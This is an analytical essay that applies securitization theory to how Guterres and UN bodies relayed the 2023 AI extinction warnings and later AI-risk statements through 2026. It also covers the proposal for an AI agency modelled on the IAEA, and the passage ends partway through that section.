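# The UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and the AI extinction warnings of 2023

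## The 2023 warnings, the UN bodies and the theory of securitization

In the spring of 2023, many of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems warned publicly that the technology might drive humanity extinct. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), passed the warning on in June and told governments to take it seriously. On 18 July, the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI. Later that year, Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body to propose ways of governing the technology.

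A claim that survival is at stake carries unusual political weight because people who accept it may also accept measures they would otherwise refuse. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as such a threat. They distinguish the speaker who declares the threat from the listeners whose agreement gives the declaration effect. This distinction raises the question of whether each UN body adopted the developers' warning as its own, ruled on it, or relayed it.

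### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed it alongside other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The preamble was more than twice as long, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern.

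Hundreds of people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter the following week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list. The chief executives of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed. Signatories from outside the Western companies included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also signed.

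The sentence identifies a danger and ranks it, but has no addressee, deadline or proposed measure. The headline of the Center's press release made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the statement only listed AI alongside nuclear war among global priorities. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also asked for the same level of effort that states had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues had suggested a remedy, "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

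Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that a future AI system might conceivably wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, because other harms from AI were as important and far more urgent. They also distrusted the company heads who asked for rules against rogue AI, arguing that the proposed interventions would entrench those executives' own power. If the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the critics argued, they ought to shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Since the signatories asked for nothing of the kind, the critics inferred that most of them thought the danger was some way off.

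### What the UN organs can do

The United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, established three organs that matter for a warning of this sort: the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General heads.

The Secretary-General works mostly by persuasion. He can speak on any subject, bring governments and experts together and appoint advisers, but none of this obliges a state to do anything. He has one stronger power, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, to alert the Security Council to anything that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security" (reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 99*, an entry in a digest of Charter practice). Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, thought the Charter's drafters had seen this article, more than any other, as what turned an administrative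 official into a political one. *In Hindsight* (2019), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, quotes him to that effect and shows how rarely his successors have relied on the article.

Hammarskjöld did not invoke Article 99 between September 1956 and September 1959. In July 1960 he borrowed its wording, without citing it, to request an urgent meeting on the Congo, and the Council authorized a military operation the next day. The Council's members decide how to respond to such warnings, and they seldom act so quickly. In 2017 Guterres wrote to the Council about the violence that was driving the Rohingya out of Myanmar, again without citing the article. He obtained the first public briefing on the country since 2009 and, in November, an agreed statement, but the members remained divided on anything stronger. He did invoke the article over Gaza in late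 2023, as Drishti IAS's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, an Indian study guide, recounts.

Security Council Report lists quieter channels too, such as the monthly lunches with the Secretary-General and the "any other business" slot in closed consultations. For a little over a year from November 2010, the UN's political affairs chief gave almost monthly "horizon-scanning" briefings on whatever worried the Secretariat. Some Council members and some of the countries under discussion objected, and the practice ended after December 2013.

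The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Procedural decisions need nine votes. Other decisions also need nine, but any permanent member can block them by voting against. The Council can therefore discuss a subject over a permanent member's objection, so a meeting doesn't show that the five agree on the subject or that a resolution on it would pass. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which all fifteen members agree on and the Council's president reads out. It has political weight but is not binding.

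The Council has the distinctive power to bind states. Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, including members that had no seat when it took them. The Council can use its strongest powers once it determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order states to cut economic relations or communications, and it may use force if that is not enough. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures of this kind. This legal procedure closely resembles what theorists of securitization describe, in which an authorized body declares a threat and a protection that normally holds no longer applies.

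The General Assembly represents far more governments than the Security Council but has much less power to compel them. Every member state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss anything within the Charter's scope, approve the UN's budget and create subsidiary organs. It can only make recommendations to states, and those on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. It must refer any peace and security question that calls for action to the Council, and it must not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is already handling unless the Council asks for one.

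### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after the city where the work began. They treat security as something people do with words. In their account, declaring that something will perish unless others act at once changes a situation, just as making a promise or declaring war does.

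The securitizing actor is whoever makes that declaration. The referent object is the thing whose survival the actor says is in danger and which has a legitimate claim to survive. It is classically a state, but in the extinction statement it is humanity. The audience is the people the actor has to convince. Exceptional measures are steps that the claim serves to justify and that normal procedure would not allow, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that securitizing an issue means persuasively portraying it as a threat, whether or not the threat is real, so calling the extinction statement a securitizing move is not a criticism of it.

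The three Copenhagen authors distinguish a securitizing move from a securitization, in which the claim has taken hold. This happens "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Floyd (2020), *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, a close reading of their 1998 book, quotes the passage. Acceptance need not come from free and equal discussion, since they think every order rests on coercion as well as consent, but the actor must at least argue the case. They list three components of a successful securitization: existential threats, emergency action, and effects on relations between states or other units that come from breaking free of rules. A looser definition by Buzan and Wæver from 2003, quoted in Stritzel (2007), requires only that a community come to share an understanding of the threat that enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

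The theory therefore has two possible criteria for successful securitization, agreement that the threat exists and the adoption of measures against it. Floyd requires the second. The choice matters for the UN because its organs can agree that something is grave and then take no extraordinary measures.

Acceptance varies in strength. Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's best-known revisers, distinguishes an audience's moral support from its formal support. Moral support is the agreement of a public or a group of peers that the threat is real and the speaker justified. Formal support is a decision by a body that can authorize the measures, such as a parliament's vote for war. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) makes a similar distinction between audiences that lend moral backing and audiences whose acceptance changes rights and duties. In the UN, applause for a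 speech and sympathetic statements by ambassadors are moral support, while a binding Council resolution is formal support. A General Assembly recommendation falls between the two, because the Assembly adopts it by a formal vote but nobody is obliged to follow it.

Floyd disputes the importance of audiences altogether. She argues that an audience is whoever a speech addresses, which for a securitizing speech means the people it promises to protect and those it warns off. Their consent is often not decisive. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, emergency measures went ahead even though many of the people they were meant to save opposed them. Her definition fits extinction badly because, if humanity is the referent object, the audience is everybody, and the term no longer separates the Council from a newspaper reader. Adam Côté's definition, which she also quotes, is more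 useful here. He defines an audience as whoever has the capability to authorize the speaker's view of the issue and to legitimize the treatment that follows. The Ebola objection does not carry over easily to the Council, because when someone asks the Council to bind states, its consent is a legal condition and requires at least nine votes.

Scholars also disagree about what kind of act a securitizing move is. Vuori sorts them into a "philosophical" camp, which includes Wæver and himself, and a "sociological" camp around Balzacq. The philosophical reading concerns what a speaker does in saying something, as when a declaration of war creates new rights and duties by convention. The sociological reading concerns what a speaker brings about by saying it, such as fear or a change of mind, which depends on the setting, the listeners' outlook and the power on each side. Vuori wants to keep the two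 kinds of effect separate because they call for different evidence. Researchers can work out the first kind from the act and the conventions around it, but not the second. He also does not measure success by a change in behaviour, and holds that a failed move still alters the setting for the next one. At the UN, the philosophical reading would involve examining the texts for who claimed what, under which article, and what obligations changed. The sociological reading would require evidence of what diplomats and their governments came to believe, which meeting records show only in part.

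A danger can also enter politics without any claim of emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who analysed twenty-five American texts and statements on AI, distinguish threat-based from risk-based securitization and both from ordinary politics. In threat-based securitization, a speaker describes direct harm to something valued and asks for exceptional action to ensure its survival. In the risk-based kind, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precaution, safety margins and better management. Ordinary politics treats the issue as one good among others, open to trade-offs. They found both kinds of security language in US government documents, while technical and scientific organizations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. By these criteria the extinction statement is a hybrid. Extinction is an existential threat, but "mitigating", "risk" and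 "priority" belong to the language of risk, and the statement contains no request for exceptional action. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already objected to this mismatch without using securitization theory.

### Actor, audience or amplifier

The evidence would differ for each of the three roles a UN body might have played. A body is a securitizing actor if it both claims in its own voice that AI endangers human survival and demands exceptional measures in response. An official who sincerely warns of a mortal danger but recommends only a study group is still engaged in ordinary politics. What counts as exceptional will often be disputed. States that negotiate and ratify a treaty are following normal procedure, even if the treaty provides for intrusive inspections. A Council order imposing the same inspections on states that had refused them would be exceptional. A letter under Article 99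 would nearly meet the first condition by its form alone, because the Secretary-General writes it on the basis of his own opinion. It would meet the second only if he also asked the Council for exceptional measures.

In securitization theory, an audience is a body to which someone addresses the claim and whose consent the proposed measures need. Fifteen ambassadors who listen to a warning about extinction are an audience in this sense only if somebody wants a decision from them, and one then has to look at what they decided.

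An amplifier repeats the claim and attributes it to others. It tells a wider public that the developers, or the scientists, say AI could end humanity. Its standing makes the claim harder to ignore, but it neither adopts the claim nor demands exceptional measures. The attribution distinguishes it from a securitizing actor, though the distinction can be slight, because an amplifier that tells governments they must take a warning seriously is already vouching for the people who gave it.

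"Amplifier" is not a Copenhagen School term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write of the press amplifying security claims, but they use the word as a description, not as a category of the theory. The closest term in the 1998 book is "functional actor", someone who significantly influences decisions in the field of security without being the referent object or the one calling for security on its behalf. The book left the idea undeveloped, and Buzan told Floyd in 2018 that he and his co-authors had "pulled [it] out of the air" while writing. Floyd redefines a functional actor as anyone who endorses or opposes a securitization for the sake of others once it is under way. She includes the news media, which she calls gatekeepers because they decide what the public hears and how. An amplifier resembles her gatekeeper, but it need not endorse the securitization and may be at work before any securitization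 exists.

In Floyd's scheme, a "securitisation requester" lacks the power to take emergency measures and presses someone stronger to take them, as arms manufacturers do with governments, sometimes from conviction and sometimes to sell weapons. She classes companies that pollute as "threateners", the source of the harm. The AI laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement arguably fit both labels, since they were asking the world to guard against a product they were building.

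A body can change roles. Floyd expects some requesters to become functional actors once a securitization is under way. Similarly, a Secretary-General who quotes the developers in one speech, then declares the danger on his own authority and demands emergency powers in the next, has gone from amplifier to securitizing actor.

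## How Guterres passed on the extinction warning

Guterres passed on the developers' warning on 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. He had called reporters to UN headquarters in New York to present a policy brief on information integrity, the UN's term for the effort to keep disinformation and hate speech from overwhelming reliable information online. The warning took up four sentences near the start of his prepared remarks.

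Guterres called the alarm bells over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) "deafening", and loudest "from the developers who designed it", according to the UN's transcript of the briefing, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said these scientists and experts had called for global action and declared AI to be an "existential threat" to humanity, "on a par with" the danger of nuclear war. He added that "we must take those warnings seriously" and promised multilateral solutions through three UN initiatives: a Global Digital Compact, a New Agenda for Peace and an accord on the global governance of AI. He never named the extinction statement, but when Edith Lederer of the Associated Press then asked him about "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists", he answered without suggesting that he had meant anything else.

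### How the paraphrase differs from the statement

The signatories had written that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign that, since even a small chance of losing everyone may deserve a great deal of attention from governments. According to Guterres, the same people declared that AI is a threat to humanity's existence. Someone who thought extinction unlikely might well have refused to sign that.

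He also changed the comparison with nuclear war. The statement places AI "alongside" other large risks, with pandemics and nuclear war as examples, but does not claim that the dangers are equal. Guterres used "on a par with", which does mean they are equal, and left out pandemics, leaving nuclear war as the only comparison. At the UN, that comparison recalls decades of arms control and inspection, and later in the same briefing he spoke favourably of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

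Guterres's phrase "existential threat" softens the claim, because it is vaguer than "extinction" and could cover a permanent collapse that some people survived. But it also moves the claim closer to what the Copenhagen School describes. The statement mixed the language of risk management with an existential danger, whereas his paraphrase contains only a threat and a referent object, humanity.

The stronger reading had already appeared in the Center for AI Safety's own press release, whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Guterres's wording is closer to that headline than to the sentence the experts signed, though it is not known whether his speechwriters worked from it. He also made the signatories sound more uniform than they were by mentioning "these scientists and experts" directly after "the developers who designed it". The list included people who had never built an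 AI system, such as the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane.

### The threat he called clear and present

In his next sentence, however, Guterres said that generative AI must not distract the world from the damage digital technology was already doing. In four consecutive sentences ending in "now", he said that online hate and lies were causing grave harm, fuelling conflict, threatening democracy and undermining public health. He said some of the UN's own peacekeeping missions and aid operations had become targets, and concluded that "this clear and present global threat" demanded coordinated global action.

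The strongest language Guterres himself used about a threat that day therefore concerned social media. He listened to the developers, but his priorities were closer to those of critics such as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who thought other harms were more urgent than extinction. Unlike them, he treated the two concerns as compatible.

Guterres proposed to address the clear and present threat with a code of conduct that governments, platforms and advertisers would adopt voluntarily. He also criticised governments that had "resorted to drastic measures", including blanket internet shutdowns and bans, which in his view had no legal basis and infringed human rights. Securitization theorists call such measures exceptional measures, and Guterres argued against them even on the danger he put first.

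### His own view under questioning

James Bays of Al Jazeera noted that Guterres had "quoted scientists and experts" on the nuclear comparison, and asked for his own assessment. Guterres began with AI's benefits for health, education and the environment, which he called immense. He said the serious problem, and "for me" the central question, was "the possible removal of human agency". He said he took the experts' testimonies seriously, but repeated that future catastrophes should not distract from people being killed and rights being violated now. He added that the world also had to make sure AI did not develop in a way that abolished human agency and created "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

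This was the closest he came that day to making the warning his own. He did not attribute the monster to anyone, and many of the signatories feared an uncontrollable AI. But he described it as an outcome to prevent so that humans would stay in control, and he did not estimate its likelihood or say that it would kill everyone.

He had already applied the idea of human agency to weapons earlier in the briefing. His example of a red line that governments could write into international law was the ban he had long sought on autonomous weapons, which he described as "able to kill without human agency". The same concept thus covered both a general-purpose AI that escapes its makers and a drone that picks its own targets. This helps explain how he could later emphasize military AI without seeming to change the subject.

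The warning had also reached Guterres directly. When Pamela Falk of CBS News asked whether he had spoken with the companies, he replied that the chief executive of OpenAI and several other experts had recently joined a meeting of his Senior Management Group, which consists of the heads of the main UN departments and agencies. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the signatories. Guterres found it interesting that the people at the front line of development were the first to say that regulation was needed, and added that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". He thought it would be a disaster if companies either refused regulation or left it entirely to governments.

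Two other answers show that he attached little urgency to the distant danger. Lederer asked whether the UN should use its convening power immediately and again in September, when world leaders would gather in New York. He answered that one member state already planned an AI summit that year, that the UN would not compete with it, and that "serious work" had to come before any summit. Joseph Klein of Canada Free Press asked whether he backed the pause in AI development that some technology executives had called for, the most drastic measure anyone raised at the briefing. Guterres called it "an interesting idea" but did not think it would solve the problem, because everything could go on as before once the pause ended.

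### How newspapers reported the briefing

Some of the coverage presented warnings that Guterres had quoted as his own claims. The headline of the Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) continued "says UN chief", and the opening sentence attributed to Guterres himself the claim that AI represented an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. The article mentioned only in the next sentence that he was citing warnings from experts.

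The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, began in the same way, with Guterres warning that AI "poses a threat to humanity on a par with 'nuclear war'". Further down, it quoted him attributing the comparison to scientists and experts. It also quoted the extinction statement, but stopped before the words "such as pandemics and nuclear war", so readers could not see how much more cautiously the signatories had mentioned nuclear war.

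The National altered other remarks too. It quoted Guterres as saying "We need to be careful we don't create a monster". That sentence is not in the transcript, where he mentions a monster at the end of a long answer that starts with the benefits of AI. The newspaper also reported that he had highlighted the harm AI was doing to peacekeeping missions and the "massive" profitability of AI, but both remarks were about digital platforms. It presented a briefing mostly about social media as one mostly about AI.

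News24Wire's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023) shows that a short report could attribute the warning accurately. It quoted the passage about the scientists and experts in full and led with disinformation and the proposed agency, though its opening blamed AI for hate and lies that Guterres had blamed on digital platforms. Three articles are too few to show how common these changes were, but they do show that his paraphrase was easy to change in these ways. It was compact and vivid, and a sub-editor had only to remove the words "scientists and experts" to make a headline about the head of the UN.

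### From the General Assembly in 2017 to the Security Council in 2023

Guterres had been speaking about AI for years before its developers issued the warning he later quoted. He became Secretary-General in January 2017 and mentioned AI that September, in his first address to the General Assembly's annual debate. In July 2023 he recalled telling the Assembly to expect dramatic effects on development, jobs and the fabric of society. In March 2018 he spoke at a security roundtable in New York on the risks and benefits of new technology. He said in his *Remarks to Turtle Bay Security Roundtable* (2018) that issues once considered to be at the frontier had "moved rapidly to the front door". According to IISD's *UN Secretary General Discusses Maximizing Security Benefits of Technology Mitigating Dangers* (2018), he was confident that these advances, including AI, could help lift millions of people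 out of poverty. In these early remarks he presented AI as a powerful technology with social costs and some bearing on security.

On 18 July 2023, five weeks after the press briefing, Guterres addressed the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which the United Kingdom had convened. He again cited the developers, saying of generative AI that "its creators themselves have warned" of much bigger, "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ahead (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He was more careful than in June, as he returned to describing the danger as a potential risk and dropped the comparison with nuclear war. Elsewhere in the speech he said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace.

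He also went further than in June by drawing a conclusion from the warning. Without action on these risks, he told the Council, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He was no longer treating the risks as somebody else's opinion. Later he argued that the Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the UN a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk". He made that claim on his own authority, but used the word "existential" only when reporting the creators' warning.

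Guterres told the Council in his own voice that terrorists, criminals or states using AI maliciously could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" on an unimaginable scale. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming, and he wanted a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Military AI was already a large part of the July speech, alongside the developers' warning.

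### Military AI takes the foreground

When Guterres next briefed the Council on AI, on 19 December 2024, he no longer cited the developers. His whole address, printed in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), quotes no warning from scientists or companies and does not mention extinction. He cited himself instead: "I have long warned about the unforeseen consequences of AI-enabled systems". He said the most critical problem was that AI was eroding human control over the use of force, since algorithms had reportedly already helped to make life-and-death decisions. He wanted states to avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs". The next speaker, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought up existential risk and denied that current systems showed any evidence of it.

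One sentence of the address, which says that the fate of humankind "must never be left to the black box of an algorithm", sounds like the extinction warning. It comes directly after a passage on nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and leads into a demand that humans keep control over decisions. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, the text issued to the press, took its title from a passage on the gap between rich and poor countries. UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* based its headline on the black box sentence and left out the weapons. The words were Guterres's own, but a headline again made the danger sound more general than it had in the speech.

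He returned to the phrase in September 2025, when the Republic of Korea held the Council's presidency. "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," he said, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, in which he cites no developers. Mishra (2025), in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, lists his four priorities as human control over the use of force, global regulatory frameworks, the integrity of information and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor nations. In June 2023 he had used nuclear weapons as a measure of how dangerous AI was, but in 2025 he cited nuclear arms control, together with aviation safety, as proof that states can agree on rules for a technology that might destabilise their societies.

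The emphasis on weapons continued in July 2026, when Guterres opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a new UN forum in which every country has a voice. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), a republished UN News report, led with his concern that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield.

### The developers return in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies again warned about their own products. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk had said that development needed to slow. On 16 September Guterres told reporters that nobody could ignore the concerns of those on the front lines of the technology that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". He said a race to the bottom on safety could one day lead to "a gigantic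 disaster at global level". Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that he had himself previously warned of the "existential" threat of "runaway artificial intelligence".

A reporter asked whether the coming week, with world leaders in New York, would be the perfect occasion for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit would make sense "at the right moment". He had given Lederer much the same answer in 2023.

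He made his fullest comparison between AI and nuclear weapons days later, when he opened the General Assembly's annual debate. The Belarusian state news agency BelTA carried his remarks in Russian under the title *Генсек ООН сравнил эпоху ИИ с периодом ядерного противостояния* ("UN Secretary-General compared the age of AI with the nuclear standoff"). In that text, he warns against underestimating the danger and adds that the developers themselves are sounding the alarm. He recalls that Cold War rivals came to see that they had to manage shared existential risks, and built ways to reduce misunderstanding and prevent catastrophe. He says AI now demands the same clarity of purpose and urgency as nuclear weapons did.

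Scientists had made the nuclear comparison in June 2023, and Guterres made it himself in September 2026. He was comparing the need for rivals to cooperate, and did not say that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. He saw the danger in "technology without accountability", as quoted in ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, rather than in the technology itself. According to the same article, he also called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, a stronger request than his lukewarm reply about a pause three years earlier. He said that international consensus should be clear on two narrower points: children must not become test subjects for unregulated systems, and machines must not make life-and-death decisions.

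By this time the warning could reach the Council without Guterres. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the members in person, and Amodei told them that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as reported in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The UN's own scientific panel had also just published a brief on the loss of human control.

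When Guterres addressed the Council on 24 November 2026, he again put the battlefield first among the risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". He turned next to falsehoods that wreck peace efforts. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* gives his last risk as an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, under which he discussed energy, water, minerals and the exclusion of poorer countries. He did ask for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of verifying their risks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) also quotes him telling the ambassadors, "Killer robots must have no place in our future." In 2023 he had wanted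 a treaty on such weapons concluded by 2026, but in this speech he was still urging states to start negotiating it.

Whether Guterres cited the developers seems to have depended on how much they were in the news and where he was speaking. He cited them in the summer of 2023 and in September 2026, when they were making headlines, but did not mention the warning in his Council speech of December 2024. The Council deals with war, and he put weapons first in his speeches there, except in July 2023. He had more reason to talk about the companies at a press briefing or in the General Assembly.

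### Article 99 and the end of his term

A letter under Article 99 would have been the clearest evidence that Guterres had adopted the warning, but there is no sign that he sent one about AI. He did not cite the article in his July 2023 or December 2024 address to the Council, and reports of his later speeches mention no such letter. He came closest in July 2023, when he told the Council that military and non-military uses of AI "could have very serious consequences for global peace and security". That resembles the article's wording, as did Hammarskjöld's request over the Congo, but Hammarskjöld wanted the Council to act within hours, while Guterres wanted it to "exercise leadership" on transparency, accountability and oversight.

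Guterres did not need Article 99, which allows a Secretary-General to raise a matter that the Council's members have left alone, to get AI onto the agenda. The United Kingdom convened the meeting of July 2023 and the United States that of December 2024. But he did not need it for Gaza either, which weakens this as an explanation for his not invoking it over AI. The Council had been meeting on the war for two months when he invoked the article in December 2023 to put the authority of his office behind his demand for a humanitarian ceasefire. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for one two days later. He wrote the Gaza letter less than five months after telling the Council that AI's creators foresaw existential risks. He evidently knew how to declare an emergency to the Council, but he treated AI as a subject for negotiation.

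Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and at the start of that month the Council had not agreed on a successor. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the informal ballot of 30 November with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results reported in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could block her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana, who represented her country at the Council's AI meeting in December 2024, followed with eight votes in favour each. Nobody can yet say whether the next Secretary-General will repeat the developers' warning, adopt it or drop it.

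### The three tests

Guterres was an audience only in a weak sense. The extinction statement was not addressed to anyone, and although Altman met Guterres's senior managers, no exceptional measure depended on the Secretary-General's consent. Guterres acknowledged this when he said that only member states could create an AI agency. The measures he could approve himself, such as expert boards and a voluntary code, were ordinary administration. In Balzacq's terms, he could give moral support, and did so when he told governments to take the warnings seriously, but he could not give formal support.

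The case for calling Guterres a securitizing actor is weak for June 2023, when he did not say in his own voice that AI endangers human survival. He came closer in July, when he called AI a long-term global risk. By September 2026, he had warned of the "existential" threat of runaway AI and drawn a parallel with the Cold War, so he had arguably made the claim his own.

But a securitizing actor must also demand exceptional measures, and Guterres never did. He asked for expert bodies, a new UN entity, shared safety testing, a framework for managing risk and a treaty on autonomous weapons. Negotiating a treaty is normal politics, however urgently someone asks for it. "Responsible pacing" might become exceptional if governments imposed it on unwilling companies, but he asked for cooperation and did not propose imposing it. An official with so little power can still demand exceptional measures,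 as he did over Gaza.

Guterres acted most clearly as an amplifier of the extinction warning in June 2023, when he attributed the claim to others, lent it the standing of his office and then took the discussion elsewhere. He also stated the claim more strongly than it had been put to him. Much of what he said in September 2026 amplified the warning too, though by then he was adding a comparison of his own. His December 2024 speech did not, because he had stopped relaying the developers' claim and was making his own, older case for human control over weapons.

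These verdicts are based on Guterres's words, as they would be on the philosophical reading of securitization. On the sociological reading, what listeners understood him to say matters as much. James Bays, who was in the room, heard him quote scientists and experts. Readers of the Oman Observer's headline the next morning learned that the UN chief had compared AI to nuclear war, and they could easily have thought the claim was his own.

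## The proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

The extinction statement contained no remedy, but OpenAI had already published a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. It appeared three weeks before Guterres relayed the warning to reporters, and by July he was recommending a version of it to the Security Council.

### From OpenAI's post to the UN

*Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI post by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, discussed future AI systems far more capable than any that existed in 2023. It proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed them and set the level of security. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this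 practicable. Companies could begin by voluntarily following some of the rules such an authority might set, and individual countries could then impose them.

The three men wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They proposed no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and thought the risks of the systems then on sale were comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposal therefore covered systems that OpenAI hoped to build but not the products it was selling. They rejected stopping superintelligence altogether because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

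OpenAI had already called for an IAEA-like regulator at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Scholars had discussed the model even earlier. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, including one from 2019 and another from 2021 that discuss the IAEA as a model. OpenAI made the idea famous, and it quickly attracted opponents. Watson rejected it the following month in *IAEA AI model has already failed*.

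Guterres did not mention an agency in his prepared remarks on 12 June, but raised it when Edith Lederer asked whether the UN should use its convening power. He first said that he could himself appoint a scientific advisory board within days and an advisory body on AI after the September summit. He then turned to what governments might do. According to the United Nations transcript, he said "I would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

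When a reporter asked Guterres to describe the agency, he replied that only member states, not the Secretariat, could create it. He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He had just complained that decades of underinvestment in public administration had left states and international organizations struggling to compete with technology platforms in scientific and technical knowledge. An agency would give governments experts of their own. OpenAI's leaders also took the IAEA as their model, but they wanted inspectors who could prevent a catastrophe.

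Guterres did not credit OpenAI with the idea, saying only that people had discussed it "on different platforms". Altman had recently met Guterres's senior managers, and Pamela Falk mentioned OpenAI's proposal in a later question. The timing makes OpenAI's influence likely.

He went further in the Security Council on 18 July. Guterres said that AI posed a long-term global risk and added, "I therefore welcome calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity. He named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models. ICAO sets safety standards that national aviation authorities apply. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments but does not regulate, so a government could agree with Guterres and still oppose any form of inspection.

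The new entity would help countries gain the most from AI and reduce its existing and potential risks. It would also run any monitoring and governance systems that states agreed on. In the same speech, the Secretary-General gave three reasons why governing AI would be complicated. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world leaving very little trace. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

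### How the IAEA works, and what an AI version would need

Governments agreed the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, in 1956, and it took effect the following year. Under the Statute, the agency's tasks are to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that states do not divert its help to military ends. Countries that join are open to full inspection only if they also sign a separate safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires of all its members without nuclear weapons. In the United Nations publication *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body counted 182 states with these comprehensive safeguards agreements.

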